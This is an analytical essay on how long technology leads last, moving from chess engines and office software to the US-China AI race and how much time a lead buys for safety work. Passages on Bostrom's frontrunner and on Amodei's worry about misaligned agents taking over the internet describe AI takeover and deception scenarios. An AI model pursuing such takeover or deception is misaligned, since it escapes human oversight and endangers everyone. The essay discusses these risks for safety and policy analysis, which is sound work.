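Stockfish began in 2008 as an offshoot of another open-source chess engine, Glaurung. In 2013 its developers set up Fishtest, a system that spreads test games over volunteers' computers. When someone proposes a change, the new version plays tens of thousands of games against the old one, and the change goes in only if the results are statistically convincing. Stockfish gained about 120 rating points in the twelve months after Fishtest began. Rivals can copy its code in a minute, but they can't as easily recruit its volunteers, who had donated more than 20,900 years of processor time by November 2026.

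The licence also helps, because it allows copying only if whoever distributes a modified version publishes the changes, which Stockfish can then adopt. Two commercial engines, Houdini 6 and Fat Fritz 2, used Stockfish's code without meeting the terms. The Stockfish team sued ChessBase, which sold Fat Fritz 2, and the two sides later settled. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped Rybka, an earlier leader, of its world titles after concluding that its author had copied from Fruit, an engine whose code had been public until 2005. Rybka's author denied it.

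The largest threat to Stockfish came from a different method. In December 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself and judged positions with a large neural network instead of human-written rules. It passed Stockfish 8 after four hours of training on a huge amount of specialised hardware. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, an advantage of about 100 points by the rating formula.

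DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but never released the program. Within weeks volunteers had begun an open imitation, Leela Chess Zero. By January 2019 it could beat the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero had beaten, and later that year it took the TCEC title from Stockfish. Meanwhile the Stockfish team improved the old method, and by its own measurements Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. By this rough comparison, which ignores the difference in hardware, AlphaZero's lead lasted about two years against followers who had only a paper to work from. DeepMind had moved on to other work, so this was close to a true catch-up time.

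Stockfish 12 then adopted the new method in September 2020, using a small neural network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, or Japanese chess, to run fast on an ordinary processor. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) estimates the gain at roughly 130 points over version 11, on top of the steady work on Fishtest. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which measures research effort by the number of tests a day, traces a sudden break in the trend of Stockfish's progress that year to the network.

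In the model of Brezis and colleagues, experience with the old technology keeps the leader from adopting the new one. The opposite happened with Stockfish, whose developers could keep their search, the part of the program that looks ahead through possible moves, and replace only the part that judges positions. Since then, the leader has also copied its rival through distillation, by training the networks in Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

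### Office software and the people who stay with it

Open imitations of Microsoft Office were copying a product that changed more slowly, and they have done worse in the market. Sun Microsystems bought a German office suite in 1999 and published its code in 2000 as OpenOffice.org, from which LibreOffice split off in 2010. The maximum size of a spreadsheet is one crude measure of how far behind Excel they were.

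| Largest sheet | Excel | OpenOffice.org or LibreOffice | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 rows | January 1997 | October 2005 | Almost 9 years |
| 1,048,576 rows | January 2007 | January 2011 | 4 years |
| 16,384 columns | January 2007 | August 2022 | 15½ years |

The first lag includes several years before the code was public. In the last, the follower took fifteen years to match Microsoft's maximum sheet size, even though Microsoft left it unchanged after 2007. A fixed target helps only a follower that is trying to reach it, and for most of that time matching the sheet size was nobody's priority, because hardly anyone wants 16,384 columns.

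By then the free programs did nearly everything most people use an office suite for, but most organisations still paid for Microsoft's. File formats are a large part of the reason. For years the world's documents were in formats whose specifications Microsoft did not openly publish until 2008, and a contract with misplaced page breaks or a spreadsheet with broken macros costs more than the licence saves. Staff are also used to Microsoft's programs. Large customers buy Office together with email and storage in contracts of several years, so dropping only the word processor may save little.

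In 2003, Munich's city government decided to move its computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, and to an open office suite. It had moved about 15,000 of them by the end of 2013, but in 2017 the council voted to go back to Windows. Supporters of the return cited trouble exchanging files and running specialised programs, while critics blamed politics and poor management more than the software. Under either explanation, ten years of work had not made it easy for the city to stay off Windows.

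### When AI does the copying

On 15 October 2026 the website decomp.dev announced that it was closing. It had been a meeting place for hobbyists who *decompile* video games, which means working backwards from the finished program to source code that people can read and change. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, as saying that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra do the work far faster, with guidance and review from people. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some groups have given up.

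Encounter complained about newcomers as much as about speed, saying they took projects that volunteers had half finished, had AI complete them and released the results as their own, without contributing anything back. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports concern about "bad actors" abusing open projects. Stockfish's licence and community meant that copying helped the leader, but the decompilers don't seem to have benefited in this way.

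Koebler reports that mostly working AI-written clones of Adobe's Creative Cloud and Microsoft Office appeared in the same week. The originals ordinarily cost hundreds of dollars a year. Small game developers have also found close imitations of their games, written without looking at the original code.

In Gan's rule, easier imitation raises δ, the rate of diffusion, which lowers the limit on the calendar lag. If imitation became four times as easy, the limit that fitted American and Chinese AI would fall from seven and a half months to under two, even if the leader used the same AI tools to move faster.

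That calculation probably goes too far for whole products. Encounter described many of the new ports of games as "half-baked" and "barely-functional", and an Office clone that mostly works still has to handle old files and macros, which kept people with Microsoft even when LibreOffice was free. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that software engineers keep saying that selling software by subscription is dying. This is evidence of alarm in the trade, but nobody has shown that customers are leaving in large numbers. A clone also matches only the version already on sale, so decompiling a game reproduces the existing game, and improving it takes further work.

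AI may weaken the other defences too. An agent that can rewrite a company's macros or convert its archive would remove some of the work of switching, so a market lead might not outlast a technical lead by seven years. This is a guess. The legal position of the clones is also unsettled.

Agents reproduced games first because the work is easy to check. In *matching* decompilation, the aim is source code that compiles to a byte-for-byte copy of the original program. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the result with the original and try again, thousands of times, without human help. TechSpot gave this as the reason in October 2026. Chess engines are almost as easy to check, although confirming each small improvement takes tens of thousands of games. An office suite is harder to check. An agent can compare how the original and the copy display a document, but it has to know which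 documents to try, and the failures that drive customers away often occur in rare ones.

Followers in AI should likewise catch up first on the abilities that are easiest to test. A follower can run its model on public benchmarks as often as it likes, but it has no comparably quick way to check whether the model will cope with long, untidy work that nobody has turned into a test. This fits the finding that open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. If so, leaders stay ahead longest in the abilities that outsiders find hardest to measure.

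## What happens to a lead when AI speeds up its own development

AI systems now do part of the work of building better ones, so a developer with stronger models can improve them faster. The extreme form of this feedback is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one with little human help. As with a slowdown, the effect on a lead depends on whether the lead is measured in performance or in time.

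Suppose the leader has 100 points and the follower has 94, and each gains 1 point a month from its own research. Once a project's AI reaches 100 points, the project can use it to work five times as fast. The leader speeds up today and the follower in six months. A year from now, the leader has 160 points and the follower has 130. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from 6 points to 30. At its original speed, the leader would have needed 30 months to gain those 30 points.

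If the leader instead sells its research AI to everyone as soon as it is ready, both speed up together. The gap stays at 6 points, and the follower can now cover it in about five weeks. If the follower never gets such an AI, the gap reaches 54 points in a year, and the follower would need four and a half years to cover it at its old speed.

| A year after the leader reaches 100 points | Performance gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
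|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Each speeds up on reaching 100 points | 30 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both speed up on the same day | 6 points | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 54 points | 10.8 months | 54 months |

The fivefold figure is only an illustration. METR calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but progress in general capability has sped up far less.

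Diffusion changes these results. Under Gan's rule, with the figures that gave a twelve-month catch-up time, if only the leader went five times as fast, it would end up 36 points ahead. The catch-up time would double to two years, but the lag would grow only from six months to about seven. If both went five times as fast and the follower still closed the same share of the gap each month by learning from the leader (δ), the lag would remain six months and the gap would grow to 30 points. If AI also made copying five times as fast, the gap would stay at 6 points and the lag would shrink to five weeks. So whether acceleration strengthens a leader depends largely on whether secrets, files and people also move between rivals faster.

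### Bostrom's frontrunner

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, or whether several projects would get there at about the same time. The answer depended on the length of the *takeoff*, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Two projects are very unlikely to go through the takeoff at the same time if it lasts days, but several almost certainly will if it lasts decades. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could easily go either way.

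In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each AI takes nine months to reach the *crossover point*, after which its own work accounts for most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower reaches crossover in month 15. The lead stays at six months throughout, but Bostrom thought the leader could use the three months before the follower's crossover to disable its rivals and make its control permanent.

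The example assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the book, pointed out that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must therefore be improving about as fast as the project during that period, which makes a large early lead harder to build.

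The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted in the same discussion that a small project could outgrow everyone else. Even with a thousandfold rise in productivity, a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and he thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. The one route he allowed for was a sudden shift in which AI research went from a tiny part of the economy to most of what mattered. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then end up with 90%, provided few people had seen the change coming.

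Acceleration also makes it less useful to ask who reaches superintelligence first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make America supreme, because supremacy depends on the difference in capability. But it also says that a small lead could widen rapidly once one group has automated AI research.

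### What past races suggest

Bostrom looked for a base rate in six weapons and space technologies that America and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
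| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The middle of this range is 20 months, but none of the lags was close to that. The three short lags are all in rocketry, where both countries had started from captured German designs. The hydrogen bomb figure depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, because in 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a simpler bomb that used some fusion. All six races were also between two superpowers that spent whatever it took, so they are a poor guide to a contest among companies.

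Kokotajlo, whose argument relied on leads of 0.3 to 3 years, has asked how often anyone holds a lead of three years or more. Half of Bostrom's races had leads that long, as did Intel in 2007 and 2011, SpaceX in landing boosters, and Western engine makers over China. All of these were in physical technologies, which need factories, materials and long testing. In software, rivals took about two years to catch Rybka and three to catch Internet Explorer, and both leaders had nearly stopped improving their products. American AI companies lead Chinese ones by months, near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

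The atomic bomb is the best test of whether a long lead in a decisive technology brings domination. America was the only nuclear power for four years. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union then. Others wanted America to use its monopoly to bargain for a strong world government. America never attacked, but in 1946 it tried a version of the bargain with the Baruch Plan, which offered to give up the bomb in return for international control of atomic energy under the United Nations, without a veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Members of KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed over whether force would have worked. One thought America could have kept the Soviet Union off balance by bombing its cities as fast as it could make bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory,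 army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

The Soviet bomb also shows how slowly a stolen idea can become a working product. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build its own because it had to produce the plutonium as well as learn the design. In AI, compute is the nearest equivalent to the plutonium plant.

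### How many discoveries a leader can keep to itself

In Kokotajlo's model, a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and each project can publish or hoard its discoveries. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, if the leader makes only a small share of all discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. But Kokotajlo thought a single company that did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

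The size of the acceleration matters too. If progress becomes five times as fast, a six-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old speed, far short of the thirty years that Kokotajlo thought plausibly decisive. For a six-month lead to equal thirty years, progress would have to become sixty times as fast.

Kokotajlo thinks leaders might still keep their lead because leaks and spying depend on people. Employees would change jobs, and intelligence agencies would recruit sources, at about the same rate as before. In Gan's terms, the pace would rise but δ would not. A reader of the review made the same point, and Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. AI may weaken this defence, since it has already made copying software much faster, and anyone who breaks into a laboratory can steal a trained model all at once.

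Christiano answered the original 2019 post by arguing that projects that keep their inventions in house would be far slower than projects that trade with the rest of the economy, because they need chips, energy and money from others. A company can try to trade while keeping its methods secret by selling the use of a model without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This only partly protects an AI company's lead, because customers can distill the model by training their own on its outputs.

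Another reader asked what would happen if ideas get harder to find as a field matures. If two projects share nothing and follow the same path six months apart, the calendar lag stays at six months whether progress speeds up or slows down. The performance gap is whatever the leader gained in the last six months, so it widens if AI speeds up research faster than ideas get harder to find, and narrows if it does not. Chipmaking is a reason for caution, since the industry needed ever more research just to keep up its old pace. The same reader noted that software turns ideas into capability with unusually few resources, but that a lead in software must eventually produce something outside software to become a strategic threat, and progress there may be much slower.

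### Nine times the compute

Christiano also thought that AI progress comes more from compute, energy and data than from clever people talking to each other. If so, the lead in compute matters most. Parrack (2026) argues this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought. On this view, America's models are only a few months ahead of China's, but its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which amounts to a lead of several years.

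Other estimates of the ratio are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's share of the compute it counted at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang, a writer on China, put the ratio at roughly seven and America's lead in models at six to nine months. The gap between the largest sites is wider. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's biggest. That is a fourteenfold difference, but a developer can spread its work over several sites.

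A laboratory with more compute can do research faster because it can run more experiments, and more copies of AI researchers, at the same time. Doubling the compute does not double the speed, because some experiments must wait for the results of others and some duplicate each other. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable.

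If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *r*, those two numbers mean that 3.5 to the power *r* is 1.9, so *r* is 0.51. That is close to a square root, so a laboratory needs about four times the compute to go twice as fast. Nobody has measured *r* well, and the American advantage depends heavily on it. The third column below shows how much the follower's calendar lag would grow each year if it learned nothing from the leader. The last column uses Gan's formula to show how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped, assuming diffusion holds the lag steady at six months.

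| Power *r* | Speed from 3.5 times the compute | Growth of the lag per year, no diffusion | Catch-up time from a six-month lag, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no waste) | 3.5 times | 8.6 months | 10.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 5.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 2.7 months | 6.8 months |

With square-root returns and no diffusion, China's lag should have grown by almost half a year in 2026. It didn't, and the Chinese record on Epoch AI's index has risen nearly as fast as the frontier. Diffusion could explain the difference, and so could returns much weaker than Parrack assumes. The last column is also hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's judgment that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Even if no compute went to waste, a 3.5-fold advantage gives a lead of less than eleven months.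 A full year would require a larger compute gap or some other American research advantage, such as better staff or better AI assistants.

At equal capability, a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute can match the rival's speed using 29% of its own compute, whatever *r* is. Weak returns reduce the speed it gains from using the rest. Parrack suggests that America could set its research compute at, say, twice China's and spend the remainder on safety and security while its lead still grew. Twice the compute gives a 41% faster pace with square-root returns (*r* = 0.5), but only 15% at *r* = 0.2. Weak returns would also make a limit on research compute less effective, since halving a laboratory's compute would slow it by 29% at *r* = 0.5 but by 13% at *r* = 0.2.

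Parrack also counts the compute used to run finished models. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14.

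### Whether cheaper training helps the follower

Better algorithms let developers train a given model with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An older CNAS report estimated that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of reaching any given capability about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

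If every laboratory learned of each improvement at once, a follower with less compute would still reach each level later. The delay in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain from these improvements. With a ratio of 3.5 and a sixfold gain, the delay is 8.4 months. If each laboratory also doubled its compute every year, the delay would fall to six months. Chinese models trail American ones by about that much, so a shortage of compute could explain the lag even if American laboratories kept no secrets. The match may be a coincidence, because both yearly rates are rough estimates.

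This delay shrinks in proportion as shared improvements arrive faster. If algorithms improved sixfold about every ten weeks instead of every year, the delay would fall from 8.4 months to about seven weeks. The leader would still have 3.5 times the compute and the better model at any given time.

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of cheaper training. It gives more developers access to existing capabilities, and it lets those with the most compute go further than before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that a follower can catch up only if the gains help laboratories with little compute much more than those with a lot, since a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both use the same improvement.

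A follower may find more efficiency gains out of necessity. DeepSeek invented a way to cut the memory its models use and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and Epoch AI cites both as signs of good research judgment. But DeepSeek published both, so its richer rivals could adopt them. Testing new methods also takes compute, which favours the leader. Efficiency gains therefore probably do little to change who is ahead. They do, however, let a follower reach any given dangerous capability sooner, and when that happens matters to a leader hoping for time to prepare.

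### How the compute advantage could fail

Parrack considers three ways the argument might be wrong. China might pool its compute when American companies could not. Export controls might fail while America was going slowly. Or America might accidentally lose its lead to China.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the worry about pooling. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and that China has enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. Parrack answers that even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. By Parrack's own ratio, the fraction is not so small. If five companies shared America's compute equally, each would have 1.8 units for China's one,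 and would need 28% of its compute to match half of China's. If China pooled all its compute for research, one such company using all of its own would have 1.8 times as much, which would make it about 1.3 times as fast, assuming square-root returns. CSIS expects pooling to get harder, because by 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

The argument holds only as long as export controls keep the ratio high. If the advantage per laboratory fell from 3.5 to 1.75, the advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would keep smuggling chips and that its chipmakers would still be behind in 2027 and 2028, when the paper expected AI to be speeding up its own development most. SMIC's failure to produce a 5-nanometre chip by June 2026 fits that forecast. Policy is less certain than manufacturing. Rhodium Group's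 *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. A slow American pace would make any loosening more damaging, because China would have more time to use the chips.

It is easy to imagine losing a lead by accident, since estimates of the lag are often wrong by two or three months. Parrack replies that America would still have nine times as many AI workers. That argument works if the models are about equal, but it is weaker if China's model is clearly better at research. Under square-root returns, a rival with 3.5 times less compute could keep pace if its AI made its research 1.9 times as productive, and its lead might then reinforce itself.

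How likely that is depends on where Chinese progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China produces from its own compute, talent and data from what it gets through America, including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help American models give Chinese researchers. As AI does more of the research, that help could become the most valuable of these. An American company that sold its best research model abroad would speed up Chinese research along with its own, but keeping the model in house would mean giving up the revenue that pays for its compute.

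## How much time for safety work a lead can buy

A leader can't spend its whole lead on safety work. It needs some of the time in case the rival is closer than it thinks, and some to get going again after a pause. A theft could also wipe out part of the lead overnight.

### From a lead to a number of months

If America leads China by six months in mid-2026, the time available for safety work depends on how long China would take to catch up, rather than on the six-month lag itself. The AI Futures Project put the catch-up time at about a year, longer than the lag because China would have less to copy once American companies stopped advancing.

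The twelve-month figure is based on China learning from America at a steady rate, but stolen knowledge arrives all at once. If hackers took research files that let Chinese developers close half the gap in a day, the catch-up formula would give about eight months instead of twelve. If they took the best American model, America would lose its lead in models and keep only its advantage in compute. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal or distill most of it, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state.

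Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is slower than stealing a model but doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A leader that pauses development but keeps its products on sale still supplies outputs that followers can train on. If it also releases a stronger model it had been holding back, it gives its followers more to learn from.

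The leader must also resume training before the rival catches up, and it can't know exactly how far behind the rival is. Estimates based on a single public release can easily be wrong by two or three months, and the rival may have a better model that it hasn't released. If America allows three months for this uncertainty and one month to restart training, the eight months become four.

A single company is much worse off, because its nearest rival is probably another American company. In July 2026 Anthropic's best model was less than a month of progress ahead of OpenAI's. A rival that close, with similar resources, would catch up before the leader noticed.

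| | America, with China behind | One American company, with another behind |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | 6 months | Less than 1 month |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | About the same |
| After a theft worth half the gap | 8 months | Less still |
| After 3 months to notice and 1 to restart | 4 months | Nothing |

The allowances for theft, noticing and restarting are guesses. Without any theft, America would have eight months instead of four. But the right-hand column doesn't depend much on these guesses. America has months for safety work only if its leading companies slow down together.

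### What the work needs

Four months is long enough to tighten security, isolate training systems from the internet and improve monitoring, but most people who want to slow down are asking for much more time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar guess in 2017, of up to two years of extra work for a careful project.

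Others think that even two years is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work.

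Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices developers make, and that the right choices can make them very small. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. It accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If careful engineering is enough, a lead of a year or two might be long enough. If the field still lacks a method that would work, nobody can say how long finding one would take, so a lead of months can't be relied on to provide enough time.

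### When to spend it

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

A month also matters more near dangerous capability because there is more danger to remove. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, but progress accelerates so much that the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three. Gan attributes three quarters of the danger to that half.

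Still, a leader has reason not to save its whole lead for the end. Estimates of the lag are so uncertain that the leader could easily miss the last safe moment to stop. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, a range too wide to pinpoint that moment.

An early pause may also use up less of the lead than it seems. If America halted for three months, the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3.5. It would widen again once America resumed full speed, because China would have less to copy, and after a year it would be back to about 5.5 points. Without the pause it would still have been 6, so America would have gained little by saving its lead for later. The gap recovers this way only if the follower depends on diffusion, not if it relies on its own research.

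Gan finds that if the period lasts 18 months, the best time for America to pause alone is at the very start. If it lasts 36 months, the best time is almost 15 months in, and the pause does less good. In both cases, Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work on weak models as on strong ones, which Amodei denies. If Amodei is right, the best time is later, though nobody has measured how much later.

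### Making the lead longer

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that policy could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It proposes that the government stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and help American companies detect and punish distillation.

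Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but Gan's rule allows a rough check. If the lag starts at six months and China's own research stays at a fifth of America's speed, as in the earlier examples, the resulting lag depends on how far policy cuts diffusion.

| Diffusion | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Where the lag settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
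| Halved | 9 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| Cut by three quarters | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Stopped | 16 months | 25 months | It keeps growing |

The bottom of Anthropic's range is plausible if policy quickly removes well over half of what China learns from America. The top requires almost complete isolation. Slowing China's own research isn't enough by itself, because the lag can never exceed about seven and a half months if diffusion stays the same. But chip controls may slow both research and diffusion, since, as Anthropic notes, a laboratory needs compute to distill a model.

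Gan's fuller model, in which compute keeps growing, gives smaller gains at first. Halving diffusion immediately lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Small cuts to either are equally useful, with a 10% cut adding about 0.6 months.

Anthropic wants the lead mainly so that democracies can set the rules for AI. It also argues that a close race makes companies release models sooner and makes governments reluctant to regulate. As evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful, it reports that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. But the May paper doesn't propose using the lead to slow down, and a longer lead creates no time for safety work if the leader continues at full speed.

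ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, disputes the paper's assumptions. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it in 2028. Ding says the forecast is always two years away. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and Ding expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armed forces too. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because China will have time to build an independent chip industry.

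This warning is fair for military and economic advantage, but it matters less for safety work, because a dangerous AI could cause a disaster from inside one laboratory long before most businesses had adopted it. AI has also changed chess engines, mathematics and software much faster than change happened in Ding's historical cases. On distillation, Ding objects that Anthropic's broad language could harm American AI developers, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain after settling a book-piracy case for $1.5 billion. Neither point shows that Chinese laboratories could keep up without distillation.

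Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The cited passage is about how the number of teams affects risk, but in their formula for two teams, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. A stronger objection is that harsher chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to give America more leverage, and neither side offers much evidence.

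### Slowing down at home

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on pacing frontier AI development. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second is the one that would stop one American company from overtaking another, but Amodei concedes that some forms of it are legally difficult without government help.

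The November essay proposed a law with five elements. The most concrete is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version and delay a pretraining run by six weeks. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as impossible and undesirable.

The AI Futures Project had offered four options in August:

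- a temporary halt to improving frontier models, enforced for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, which leaves about 5% for making models stronger;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to automate AI research;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, which outside assessors would estimate.

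By December it thought the fourth option was not yet the right way to pace AI. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If negotiation failed and China seemed set on racing, he would have America move as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

Opponents of a moratorium say that China would win. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead.

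The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If China's catch-up time is twelve months, its progress would fall by more than half in the first six months of an American halt, but it would still be gaining on America. A short slowdown would use up part of the lead, and a long enough one would use up all of it. Johnson's argument is therefore strong against a two-year halt but weak against a three-month one. Amodei argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

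Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown that began on the same day for every company would keep them in the same order, which benefits the leader. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

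### What the proposed rules would do

The proposed rules would provide less time than Amodei asks for. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, presumably because the waiting period would have applied to more generations of AI by then. Both estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

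On this modelling, Anthropic's 14-day version, which holds each new model back from research for two weeks, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though Lifland thinks the effect would be slightly larger. These estimates are all medians of very wide ranges.

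Gan tries to calculate how much risk a lead avoids, which is different from how much time it gains. In the model, danger comes from both using a powerful AI and training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings stay useful for later AIs. America starts six months ahead, and China races throughout.

| What America does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if the other country's AI stays dangerous |
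|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Races, but spends 25% of its compute on safety | 57% | 99% |
| Spends 5% on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with models some months old | 87% | 97% |

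The two pauses are equally long, but the one with no safety research lowers risk by only 9 percentage points, and China overtakes America during it. A halt that only redirects compute to customers, like the AI Futures Project's first option, would therefore waste most of the lead.

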